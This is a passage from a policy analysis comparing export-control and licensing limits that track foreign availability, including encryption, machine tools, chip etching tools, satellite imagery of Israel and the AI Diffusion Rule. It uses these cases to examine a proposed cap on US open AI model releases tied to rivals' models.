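The influence of foreign products is harder to assess. In early 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration still called claims about them inaccurate. A year later it recognised "the continued development of foreign-made encryption" and described the new policy as a response to international markets. Yet the number of known foreign products had risen by only 22 per cent between December 1997 and May 1999, and the later report still said that few countries could make highly sophisticated ones. The clearest foreign influence was European Union regulation, since the United States changed its own rules in 2000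 to keep them consistent with the EU's. On this evidence, commercial demand and lobbying probably did most to end the limits, and foreign products mattered mainly because lobbyists could cite them.

A limit that automatically followed foreign products would have risen much sooner. Swiss researchers had published a 128-bit cipher called IDEA by 1991, and Hoffman and colleagues found at least 54 foreign products that used it. They also found at least 36 that used the Blowfish cipher, many apparently with its longest key, 448 bits. If the limit had followed the longest key in any foreign product, a single one of these would have raised it to 448 bits, even if that product accepted one-letter passwords. Schneier, an American, designed Blowfish, so a design published in the United States would have raised the American limit because foreign companies used it.

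Nobody can search through all possible 128-bit encryption keys, so a 448-bit key makes the NSA's job no harder in practice. Once officials had accepted 128 bits, they could drop the limit on key length without worrying about later products with longer keys. AI has no known level beyond which more capability stops adding to the danger, so officials would face the decision again with every stronger model.

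## What happened with machine tools and chipmaking equipment?

The foreign suppliers of computers and encryption were mostly in allied or neutral countries. But American officials concluded that China itself made some of the machine tools and chipmaking equipment they were refusing to sell it. This case is much closer to the AI proposal, in which the rival is also the supplier. The United States lifted the control on one type of chipmaking tool and later restored part of it.

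### What a five-axis machine tool does

A milling machine cuts metal with a spinning tool. In a simple one, the cutter moves in straight lines along three axes relative to the metal, sideways, back and forth, and up and down. A five-axis machine adds two rotations, so the cutter can approach the part from almost any angle. If a computer moves all five axes at once, the machine can cut a continuously curved surface, such as a turbine blade, in one operation. With fewer axes, the operator has to stop and reposition the part, which adds error each time.

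*Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools* (Watts, Bolton and Miller, 2009), a study for BIS, lists uses for these tools that range from making moulds for shoe soles to making quiet submarine propellers, missile gyroscopes and parts for nuclear weapons. Accuracy matters for many of these uses, and makers give it in microns (thousandths of a millimetre) as the gap between where the computer sends the cutter and where the cutter stops.

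Two machines with the same stated accuracy can differ a good deal in use, partly because makers test to different national and international standards. One five-axis model was accurate to 8 microns under an international standard and to 4 under a Japanese one. A short machine is also easier to make accurate than a long one. The stated accuracy covers movement along a single line, whereas a five-axis cut depends on how errors combine throughout the working space. Rigidity, the computer controller and the operator's skill matter too.

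Software can also change a machine's measured accuracy. Suppose the computer sends the cutter to 100 millimetres ten times, and it stops at 100.010 every time. Because the 10-micron error is constant, the computer can nearly eliminate it by subtracting it from each command. A limit based on accuracy could therefore miss a machine that the buyer can easily correct. In May 2015 the United States and its partners switched to repeatability, which measures how much the stopping points scatter. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015), repeatability is the best accuracy a machine can achieve, and using it might close a loophole. The new thresholds for five-axis machines were 1.1 microns for travel under a metre, 1.4 for travel of one to four metres, and 6 for longer travel.

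### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's members restricted advanced machine tools together, so the restriction depended on each country enforcing it. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, part of the Japanese electronics group, sold the Soviet Union milling machines with up to nine axes. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controllers. The export papers falsely described the machines as simpler ones that CoCom allowed. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard to make propellers.

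A former employee of a trading company involved in the sale told CoCom about it in late 1985, and the affair became public in 1987. American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, but how much the machines contributed is uncertain because the submarines had begun to get quieter before they arrived. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, but the Soviet shipyard kept the machines.

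American restraint achieved very little at that shipyard, because a few machines from two allied companies were enough. The control may still have had some effect elsewhere, since the Soviet Union had to find companies willing to break the law, and its arms factories could not all order what they liked on an open market.

### McDonnell Douglas's sale to China

When CoCom disbanded in March 1994, its former members agreed to keep controlling five-axis tools but no longer needed each other's consent to sell them. Two months later the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas applied to export machine tools from a plant it was closing in Ohio. The plant had made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile. The buyer was CATIC, a Chinese state company that purchased for both the armed forces and civil aviation. It was to use the tools for airliners that McDonnell Douglas was building with Chinese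 factories.

GAO reviewed the sale in November 1996. Nineteen of the machines needed individual licences, and ten of those had five axes. Commerce Department officials argued that the machines were 9 to 26 years old and that China could buy similar or better ones elsewhere. Defense Department officials answered that ten five-axis machines were a significant increase over earlier exports, and that an old machine tool, easily upgraded with new electronics and software, may perform as well as a new one.

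The claim about foreign supply was partly right. Japan, Germany and other countries were marketing advanced machine tools in China, but they also had export controls, and nobody established whether they would have approved these particular sales. China's own industry could not yet mass-produce five-axis machines to Western standards, and some industry officials thought that would take another 5 to 10 years.

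Foreign supply was also only one consideration. The machines were worth about $5 million, but CATIC had warned McDonnell Douglas that the purchase would have "a big influence" on an airliner programme reportedly worth about $1 billion.

The Commerce Department approved the licences on 14 September 1994, on condition that the machines stay in one place until a new factory was ready and then make only airliner parts. When McDonnell Douglas took an inventory in March 1995, it found that six machines had gone to the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which built fighter aircraft and cruise missiles.

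### The 2009 assessment

By 2009 China had its own five-axis machine tool industry. Watts and colleagues counted 20 Chinese companies that made 112 models and 22 Taiwanese companies that made 64. They concluded that the American control on certain five-axis milling machines was ineffective, because China and Taiwan could get enough machines of comparable quality from non-American sources. They had too little evidence to conclude the same about grinding machines.

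American rules then controlled any five-axis milling machine, however inaccurate it was. Watts and colleagues compared machines by accuracy instead. Among those with less than two metres of travel, the best Chinese machines reached 8 microns under the international standard, and the best American ones reached 3. The word "certain" limited the finding to machines in this class that were accurate to 8 microns or worse. The finding therefore left out the better American machines, much as a cap on AI models set at the Chinese level would leave out the better American models.

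There was little evidence of the machines' quality. Watts and colleagues took their figures for foreign machines largely from websites, brochures and trade shows, and only 23 of the 112 Chinese models had both an accuracy figure and a named standard. Most of the machine makers they surveyed, and the US government's measurement institute, preferred a measure of accuracy throughout the working space, but few makers had adopted a standard for it, so Watts and colleagues used accuracy along a line.

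The evidence of quantity was similarly weak. China made 126,268 computer-controlled machine tools in 2007, but that total included simpler types. A working group of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, whose members had an interest in looser controls, said that domestic and foreign supply already met China's military demand. The evidence that the Chinese armed forces could get domestic machines was better. A representative of one large Chinese maker said the military was a customer, and another maker had sold five-axis machines to three institutes that develop rockets and spacecraft.

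Chinese supply also depended partly on allied companies. The most common computer controller in both Chinese and Western machines was a German model from Siemens, though several Chinese firms could make their own. Chinese machine tool makers had bought German competitors and formed joint ventures with Japanese and French ones. The machines counted as Chinese under the test, but some would have been harder to build if America's allies had been stricter.

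The American share of world exports in the broad trade categories that include five-axis machines fell from about 7.5 per cent in 2002 to 4.3 per cent in 2007, while Chinese exports in those categories nearly quadrupled, from $104 million to $400 million. American producers estimated that export controls cost them $95.8 million in five-axis sales between 2005 and 2008, though one company accounted for $65 million of this. German and French firms often made those sales instead.

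Exporters blamed slow licensing. American export licences for China took about three and a half months on average, and a third took five months or more. Swiss companies waited two to four weeks, but other European companies and Japanese ones waited about three months, only slightly less than the American average. Export controls also can't explain why three-quarters of the American users surveyed had bought foreign five-axis machines, since they needed no export licence to buy American ones. Many thought the foreign machines were more precise.

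American Machinist's *We told you so* (2009) took the assessment as confirmation that China could get any five-axis machine it wanted. The actual finding was narrower, since it excluded grinders and the most accurate milling machines. Paul Freedenberg, a lobbyist for the manufacturers, had spent a decade trying to persuade the Defense Department that nobody could keep a technology almost 40 years old from an economy as large as China's. The 2015 thresholds partly reflected this view, as they exempted less precise five-axis machines from the national security control.

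### How China's etching tools ended a control

A chipmaker builds a chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. It prints a pattern on each layer, then removes the material the pattern leaves exposed. Plasma etching removes this material with an electrically charged gas. An "anisotropic" etching tool cuts mostly straight down, which keeps neighbouring features from running into each other.

The United States required a licence to sell China tools that could etch features of 65 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) or less evenly across the wafer. The tools help make chips for phones and computers, but also for radar and military satellites. In July 2014 the trade association SEMI petitioned BIS to find that China already had a comparable tool from a Chinese manufacturer. A successful petition would render the American control "baseless", according to Semiconductor Digest's *SEMI wins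 request for etch equipment export control review*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 July 2014 | BIS receives SEMI's petition |
| 8 September 2014 | BIS opens an assessment and allows 15 days for comments |
| 9 February 2015 | BIS publishes its finding that China has a comparable tool |
| 21 May 2015 | Exporters may use a licence exception for civilian buyers |
| December 2015 | The Wassenaar Arrangement agrees to delete the control |
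| 20 September 2016 | The United States deletes it from its own list |
| 7 October 2022 | New controls on chipmaking equipment for China begin |
| 17 November 2023 | A new control on the most precise etching tools takes effect |

In its *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for the names of comparable Chinese models, production and sales figures, and any test results. Officials then visited a company in China that made such tools and a chip factory there that used one. According to the Federal Register (2015), BIS found that the tools met all four parts of the foreign availability test.

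This was much better evidence than a brochure, because the officials saw that a paying customer had put a Chinese tool into use. But the published finding doesn't name either company or give figures for output or performance, so outsiders cannot judge whether the quantity was sufficient. The finding came just under seven months after the petition, less than half the average time for such cases in the 1980s.

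Lifting the control took longer because it came from a list that the United States had agreed with its Wassenaar partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could relax its own licensing in May 2015, but it waited for the partners to agree before deleting the entry. Its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) confirms that they agreed because of the finding. Officials later gave 2015 as the year of decontrol, although the entry stayed on the American list until September 2016, 26 months after the petition.

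The decision lifted controls even on American tools that were better than the Chinese one. The old control covered every tool that could etch at 65 nanometres or below, however advanced, and the whole entry was removed once China had a tool that met this description. Suppose the Chinese tool could etch features of 40 nanometres and the best American tool could manage 15. A cap at the Chinese level would have lifted the control only on American tools that could etch no finer than 40 nanometres, while the actual decision would have lifted it on all of them.

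### The return of controls

On 7 October 2022 BIS announced broad new controls to slow China's military modernisation, including its work on AI. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), restrictions on chipmaking equipment took effect immediately, limits on Americans' support for advanced Chinese chip factories on 12 October, and controls on advanced chips and supercomputers on 21 October.

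Dry etching tools returned to the list a year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The new entry covers tools precise enough for the most advanced chips, whose transistors have complex three-dimensional shapes. BIS stated that only Wassenaar members made such tools, and China is not a member. The government reversed its 2015 decision only in part, leaving less precise tools off the list and controlling the ones it thought China could not yet make. If that judgment was right, the result is close to a cap at the Chinese level, after seven years in which the list had no entry for etching tools.

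But BIS did not apply the old test in full, because that test also counted allied suppliers, and Japanese or European companies might sell advanced tools to China. Companies raised this objection in their comments on the 2022 rule and warned that foreign manufacturers would "design out" American parts to avoid the controls. BIS replied that the danger was too urgent to wait for a formal agreement with the Wassenaar partners. It did narrow some entries. For example, one company pointed out that chipmakers had used tungsten deposition equipment for more than two decades to make older chips, and BIS made that entry more specific.

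In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) revised the equipment entries again, with most of the changes binding from the end of that month. The bureau said it aimed to slow China's development of advanced AI and impair the country's efforts to build its own chip industry. The prospect of more Chinese toolmakers was now a reason to impose a control, whereas the existence of one had been a reason to lift a control in 2015.

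Restricting a rival's access to chips and chipmaking tools could also slow the rise of a limit tied to its AI releases. American AI companies that hope to publish stronger open models would then have a reason to want those restrictions to fail.

### What a government can take back

A government that regrets selling equipment still has some control over it. After the machines were discovered in Nanchang, the Commerce Department suspended the licences for four large ones that had not yet left the United States. It refused to let the others stay there and had them moved to the Shanghai factory that assembled the airliners. The last one arrived in August 1996, about 17 months after the discovery, and GAO found that nobody had misused any of them. A senior Commerce official credited CATIC's written promise about how it would use the machines. China also had a reason to cooperate because it still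 wanted the airliners.

Manufacturers can build some control over a machine into the machine itself. By 2007 several companies, including the Japanese firms Mori Seiki and Mazak, were installing sensors that disable a machine tool if someone moves it. Complex equipment also needs spare parts and skilled maintenance, often from the company that made it. The US export rule of October 2022 took advantage of this dependence by requiring Americans to get a licence before supporting production at advanced Chinese chip factories.

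Suppose a Chinese factory has 100 American etching tools when export controls are restored, and each year a tenth of the working tools fail for lack of parts. After five years, about 59 would still work (100 × 0.9^5), or more if Chinese firms learned to make the parts. Milling machines are more durable, and GAO noted that both American and foreign companies offered to refurbish them in China. Restoring a control therefore reduces the buyer's existing capability but rarely eliminates it, and the speed of the decline depends on the equipment.

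Published weights leave the government with much less.

| Remedy | Machine tool or chipmaking tool | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stop further supply | Works for anything not yet shipped | Fails, because anyone with a copy can make more |
| Withdraw parts and servicing | Wears down the buyer's stock over time | Has little effect, because a file does not wear out |
| Move or disable the item | Sometimes works, if the owner cooperates or the maker built in a sensor | Fails, because nobody knows where all the copies are |
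| Withhold the next version | Works | Works |
| Remove what the buyer has learned | Fails | Fails |

The limit in the last row also applies to equipment controls. An engineer who has taken apart an American etching tool still knows how it works after the export licence ends, and a propeller stays quiet after the machine that cut it breaks down.

An error in comparing two AI models would therefore be harder to correct than an error about etching tools. Suppose testers score a Chinese model at 150, and an American company publishes a model of the same strength. A year later, the testers find that the Chinese model should have scored 140. They can lower the limit for the next release, but the American model stays in circulation, 10 points above the correct limit. If BIS had made a similar mistake about the Chinese etching tool, it could have restored the control and stopped the next shipment.

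Models do go out of date much faster than milling machines, some of which were still useful after 26 years. Once a rival publishes something stronger, the mistaken release adds little. But that could take months or years, and until then anyone who downloaded the American model has an ability the rule was supposed to withhold. Officials should therefore demand stronger proof of equivalence before allowing a model's release than before allowing a machine's sale. A factory visit and an unpublished report may have been enough for etching tools, because a mistake would have let through some years of shipments.

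## Which rules have already moved with what others publish?

In the export cases, officials changed a limit after deciding that a foreign equivalent existed, and the decision could take years. A few other rules build the comparison into the limit. The longest-running one bars American companies from selling satellite images of Israel that are more detailed than those foreign companies sell. The US government later used a similar comparison to license all private imaging satellites, and in January 2025 it included one in an export rule for AI models. AI companies and the European Union have also drawn up their own versions.

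### Satellite images of Israel

Two archaeologists, Zerbini and Fradley, traced the origin of the Israeli limit in *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine* (2018). In 1994 an American company called Eyeglass planned a ground station in Riyadh that would have given the Saudi authorities detailed images of the whole Middle East. In May 1995, after months of Israeli lobbying, Eyeglass promised not to cover Israel. President Clinton had declassified more than 860,000 old spy satellite photographs that February, and on 25 June 1996 one of them, showing the Dimona nuclear reactor, appeared on the front page of Israel's most-read newspaper. Senator Jon Kyl proposed a restriction the next day.

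The resulting law, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment of 1996, allows the government to license an American company to collect or distribute satellite images of Israel only if the images are "no more detailed or precise" than those available from commercial sources. The same condition applies to declassifying spy photographs. No other country has this protection. Michigan Public (2023) cites an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists who pointed out that it does not cover even the United States.

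The usual measure of detail is ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper image. A tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide fills about 6 pixels at 2 metres per pixel and about 150 at 0.4 metres per pixel. The legal limit is therefore the smallest ground sample distance on the market, whereas a limit on AI models would be the highest capability score.

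The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Commerce Department agency that licenses private imaging satellites, had to find that number. In November 1996 it accepted a limit of 1 metre. The sharpest Russian images on sale had a resolution of 2 metres, but they were on film, and officials judged them equivalent to 1-metre digital images. In July 1998 the State and Commerce Departments overturned this and set the limit at 2 metres, because they found no 1-metre images that customers could readily and reliably buy. Photonics Media's *US Halts Satellite Images of Israel* (1998) explained that a 2-metre image could still reveal a tank, while a 1-metre image could reveal a rifle box.

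The first change to the limit made it stricter, even though foreign companies had not withdrawn anything. Officials had changed their minds about how to compare film with digital images and what "available" meant.

### Why the 2-metre limit lasted

In regulations issued in 2006, NOAA promised to review the foreign market at least once a year and publish its findings in the Federal Register. The test was whether sharper images were "readily and consistently available in sufficient quantities from non-U.S. sources". Zerbini and Fradley could find no published results from these reviews, only a brief mention of one in 2007 that changed nothing.

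Meanwhile, the foreign market changed a great deal. The European company Airbus launched one Pléiades satellite in December 2011 and another in December 2012. Their cameras record detail down to 0.7 metres, sharpened to 0.5 by processing, and by 2017 their images covered all of Israel and the Palestinian territories. South Korea's Kompsat-3A, launched in 2015, records detail down to 0.55 metres, and its images are sold processed to 0.4, though its archive by then covered only 6 per cent of Israel. Images sharper than 1 metre were also on sale from Spanish and Anglo-Chinese satellites.

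The Turkish satellite Göktürk-2 got more press attention than any of these, but its launch could not affect the limit because it was a military satellite and Turkey was not going to sell its images. In 2011 a blogger had suggested that those images would free American companies to sell equally sharp ones.

Zerbini and Fradley wanted sharper images because they were training Palestinian archaeologists to monitor ancient sites, and looters' pits do not show up at 2 metres. When they tried to buy some in February 2017, one American retailer first refused to sell them Pléiades images and then agreed. Another insisted it could not sell Pléiades images of the area at better than 2 metres, but offered Kompsat-3A images, which were sharper than those from Pléiades. Both retailers could legally sell either, because the law binds satellite operators with an American licence, and these images came from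 foreign operators. Zerbini and Fradley argued that the law already required a new limit of 0.5 metres and that the change was five years overdue.

They suggested several reasons for the delay. NOAA had too little money to oversee a fast-growing industry, and any decision would have drawn it into the politics of the Middle East. American satellite companies had little to gain from raising the subject and might have annoyed the government that licensed them. Many buyers and sellers assumed that sharp images of Israel were illegal everywhere. By contrast, when the American company DigitalGlobe cited foreign competition and asked NOAA to lower its worldwide limit from 0.5 to 0.25 metres, NOAA agreed, though slowly.

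*EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant* (Fradley, 2020) reports that the two archaeologists assembled their evidence in two weeks in March 2017 and emailed NOAA. NOAA did not reply, but by August it had begun a review, which took more than a year. In its *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery* (2018), NOAA kept the limit at 2 metres. It acknowledged that foreign companies were capturing sharper images but found that very few were for sale, that customers had to apply for them, and that the terms of sale often stopped customers from passing them on.

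These obstacles matter much less to a hostile army than to a newspaper or a map website, because an army can apply through a front company and has no wish to publish what it buys. If the limit was meant to protect Israeli military sites, NOAA was asking about the wrong customer. Its answer makes more sense if the aim was to keep sharp images from the general public.

### The change to 0.4 metres

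Fradley and colleagues in Washington kept up the pressure, and NOAA began another review, this time publishing some of its method. Brothers (2020), in *Kyl-Bingaman Update*, counted 12 companies in 8 foreign countries with satellites capable of resolution finer than 2 metres. NOAA contacted 16 operators and resellers. Five sold such images of Israel, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. The agency also obtained 12 sample images and had each analysed twice, independently. The sharpest had a resolution of 0.4 metres, and the actual resolution was always within 10 centimetres of the advertised one.

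In July 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce changed the resolution limit from 2 metres to 0.4, for old images as well as new ones, in its *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020). The department added that very few foreign companies were capturing anything sharper, and it invited the public to send evidence if that changed.

Members of an advisory committee asked how NOAA had established that the images were available. NOAA had not bought any, SpaceNews reported, because sellers had supplied free samples. Brothers told the committee that the main change since 2018 was the growth of international resellers. That may be part of the explanation, but Zerbini and Fradley had already found American resellers offering the images in 2017. Persistent outsiders and a more thorough reviewer probably made as much difference as changes in the market.

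The choice of 0.4 metres also depended on what NOAA measured. The sharpest sample was a processed image, and processing can give an image a finer resolution than the camera's own, as with Kompsat-3A. A limit based on camera resolution might have been 0.55 metres. AI testing has a similar problem, because a model's scores depend on the tools and prompting that testers add.

The Times of Israel's *Israel reportedly worried as US allows higher resolution satellite imagery* described Israeli concern that enemies would learn about sensitive sites. But the US government had found that those enemies could already buy equally detailed images elsewhere.

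The limit stayed at 2 metres for 22 years, then dropped to 0.4 metres in one step, about eight years after Pléiades images went on sale. The law required the limit to follow the foreign market, but the limit didn't change until someone measured that market, and the law set no deadline for measuring it and no penalty for failing to. An eight-year delay in an AI release limit tied to what rivals publish would span many generations of models.

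### The 2020 satellite licence tiers

Two months before it changed the Israeli limit, the Commerce Department applied the same idea to private imaging satellites. A draft rule had sorted them into "low risk" and "high risk", but the final rule, NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), sorted them by who else could supply the same data. The Space Review called the result a surprising turn in the industry's favour.

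| Tier | Who else supplies substantially the same data | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppliers that the Commerce Department does not license, such as foreign companies | Minimum conditions |
| 2 | Only other American licensees | Minimum conditions, plus the owner's consent before photographing another object in orbit |
| 3 | Nobody | Minimum conditions, plus possible temporary restrictions |

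The comparison uses unenhanced data, which is what the satellite records before any sharpening, so it avoids the difficulty with processed images. The department used the futility argument to justify regulating Tier 1 lightly, as Breaking Defense (2020) explained. It even exempted Tier 1 companies from "shutter control", a temporary order to stop photographing a particular place, according to the National Law Review's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) Amends Licensing of Private Remote Sensing*.

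The second tier shows why a rule might treat home and foreign suppliers differently. If every supplier of some kind of image holds an American licence, the US government can restrict them all, but the restriction stops working once a foreign company sells the same image. This is a better reason for ignoring home releases than the wish to compete with a rival. It doesn't fully apply to published AI models, because a government cannot recall a published model's weights, whether the model is American or Chinese.

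Officials have seven days from a complete application to choose a tier, which is quick by the standards of export control. They consult the Defense and State Departments as appropriate, according to Counsel Stack's copy of *§ 960.6 Application categorization*. NOAA has also issued foreign benchmarks for the comparison, as in *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023* (2023). A satellite stays in its tier until officials decide that foreign progress, or some other fact, justifies a lower-numbered one, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Tier Categorization*. The tier can also change if the company asks to modify its licence, but officials cannot move a satellite to a stricter tier on their own initiative.

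The department also set a three-year limit on how long it could restrict a satellite capability that no one else had, according to Defense Daily's *NOAA Eliminates Certain Restrictions on Commercial Remote Sensing Companies*. A company with a unique camera could therefore count on eventually selling its best images, even if no foreign rival caught up. As reported, the July 2026 idea of a cap on American open models had no expiry date. In August 2023 NOAA lifted many of the Tier 3 restrictions but kept the separate limit on imagery of Israel, Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue* reported.

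The tiers were still in the federal code in August 2026, but freeing companies from formal orders has not ended government influence over the images they release. In November 2026, Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, relayed a New York Times report that the Trump administration had pressed satellite companies to withhold sharp images of conflict zones, particularly in the Middle East. Planet Labs, an American company, had extended a hold on its images of Iran and nearby Gulf states in March. It said it had consulted experts inside and outside the government but had made the decision itself, according to Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access*.

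### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the first US rule to compare AI models in this way. It came in the last week of the Biden administration and controlled exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights.

A company needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model abroad if training the model had taken 10^26 or more operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. BIS would normally refuse the licence. The main exception was for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories, which could receive the weights under security conditions. The rule also covered some foreign models trained on chips made with American technology. It did not restrict hosted access, so a customer in Brazil could still use an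 American model over the internet.

BIS based its 10^26 threshold partly on foreign availability. Copies of models below it were already stored around the world, and foreign developers also offered such models, so controlling them "would be ineffective". BIS expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

Published weights were free of control at any level. BIS knew of no open-weight model that had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now". Under Note 1 to the new control, people adapting published models could also add up to 2 × 10^25 operations of further training, or 25 per cent of a figure defined in Note 2, whichever was higher, without bringing the result under control.

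### How Note 2 worked

Published models were exempt from the licence requirement. Without a further exemption, a company would have needed a licence to move its closed model to a data centre abroad even if anyone could download a stronger published one. BIS reasoned that nobody planning an attack would bother to steal the weaker model, so Note 2 also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best published one.

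BIS described this exemption in its explanation of the rule as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The wording of Note 2 is different. It exempted a model if its developer had used fewer training operations than anyone would need to train a model as capable as the best published one, "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". Applying it would have taken four steps:

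1. Find the most advanced published model.
2. Measure its capability on a set of common benchmarks.
3. Estimate how many operations it takes to train a model with that capability.
4. Compare that estimate with the number of operations used to train the closed model.

Let K(t) be the capability of the best published model at time t, and let N(K) be the number of operations needed to reach capability K. A closed model trained with C operations needed no licence if

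C < max { 10^26, N(K(t)) }

So the rule began with capability and then converted it back into training operations. This was practical because a company knows how many operations it has used and can plan for a threshold before training begins, whereas it learns a benchmark score only afterwards. BIS also thought training operations were a reasonable proxy for performance, though it said it would consider better measures as they became available.

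The proxy can be wrong in both directions. Suppose the best published model scores 150 and officials put N at 3 × 10^26. The three closed models here are invented.

| Closed model | Training operations | Score | Stronger than the best published model? | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical training | 2 × 10^26 | 145 | No | No |
| Very efficient training | 2 × 10^26 | 160 | Yes | No |
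| Wasteful training | 5 × 10^26 | 140 | No | Yes |

The second model is the worrying one. BIS itself had noted that closed developers had secret improvements to their methods that got more capability from the same computing power. If officials estimated N from how open developers train, they would have exempted some closed models stronger than anything published.

Officials could have estimated N from the best secret methods instead. If those methods needed only 1.5 × 10^26 operations to reach a score of 150, the threshold would have been half as high, and the very efficient model would have needed a licence. But to make that estimate, officials would have needed to know the leading companies' secret methods. Note 2 did not specify whose methods counted.

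Progress in training methods also lowers N. If developers learn to reach a score of 150 with half as many operations each year, N drops from 3 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^26 in a year, unless somebody publishes a stronger model. A company whose model needed no licence in January might need one in December, even though no one had withdrawn a published model. A limit set directly on capability would not have this defect.

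### Who would have decided, and whose models counted

An exporter could judge for itself whether Note 2 covered its model, relying on guidance that BIS would post on its website or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute (now renamed) and the Department of Energy. For more certainty, it could ask BIS for a ruling. Self-assessment would have spared officials from examining every model, but two companies could have reached different answers about similar models, particularly while there was no agreed list of benchmarks. How well such benchmarks can show that two models are equally capable is a separate and large question.

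Under the Diffusion Rule, any published model counted, whatever its country of origin. A release from China or from Meta in California could have freed American closed models for export. Since publication needed no licence, American developers could have raised the threshold themselves by publishing. The rule used anyone's releases to determine how freely companies could move closed weights, whereas the July 2026 proposal would have used only rivals' models to determine whether American companies could publish at all.

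In January 2025, Note 2 probably exempted no models. BIS thought the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones and knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the best open model was presumably below the basic threshold. The exemption would have had an effect only once someone published a stronger model.

### Chip allocations 12 months behind

The same rule also tied a limit to the home frontier. Data centre companies outside the closest allied countries could apply for approved status. Each approved company could install up to a set amount of computing power in each country. BIS chose amounts that would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the computing clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

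BIS measured the allocations in total processing performance, the combined speed of the chips. They rose from 633 million units in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.9 billion a year later and 5.1 billion in 2027. On average, they doubled every eight months over those two years.

BIS based these numbers on a forecast of the frontier and wrote three years of them into the rule, so they would not have adjusted automatically to actual progress. Companies could plan around the published schedule, but the allocations would have been more than 12 months behind the frontier if progress had been faster than forecast, and might have caught up with it if progress had been slower. BIS planned to review the allocations for later years annually with three other departments.

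Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries that the rule placed in a second tier. The objections were mainly about chips and allies, and Note 2 played no visible part in the decision. AGORA, a database of AI laws, now lists the rule as defunct (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). No company had to rely on Note 2, so there is no record of how officials would have chosen the benchmarks or estimated N.

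### What companies allow themselves

Some AI companies have similar clauses in their voluntary safety policies. These clauses cover safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security measures that prevent theft of the model's weights. The company itself decides whether a competitor's release justifies changing its safeguards.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own requirements in a field if another developer releases a highly capable, risky system in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

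The last condition requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, but the competitor's safeguards still set the minimum. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a competitor's block 40 per cent. This condition alone would allow OpenAI to lower its rate to 41 per cent. A third company with the same policy could then cite the same competitor and do the same. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

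Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* long contained a similar exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its contribution to the total risk would be small. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, so competitors' behaviour now shapes the whole policy rather than a single exception.

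The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended some of its measures to the whole industry, since they would do little good if only one company adopted them, and warned that the company's own adoption might depend on what others did. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, reserved its highest level of concern for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that added nothing to what attackers could already do with other tools would not reach that level.

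Meta's definition comes closest to a limit tied to what rivals publish, because each dangerous model someone else publishes makes Meta's next one less likely to be unique. OpenAI's clause is stricter, since it permits a change in response to a competitor's release only after several further tests. That change may also be easier to reverse, because a company can restore the filters on a hosted model the same day.

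### The European Union's safe reference models

The European Union instead uses a comparison with existing models to reduce the safety work for some new ones. Its *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models have to assess "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. They have less to do for a "similarly safe or safer model" and, in particular, do not have to bring in independent outside evaluators.

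To use this provision, a developer compares its new model with a "safe reference model". The reference must either have been on the EU market before the Code appeared or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also have no good reason to think the reference's risks are unacceptable, and must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. Knowing enough is easy for a company's own earlier models and possible for an open-weight model, but difficult for a competitor's closed model.

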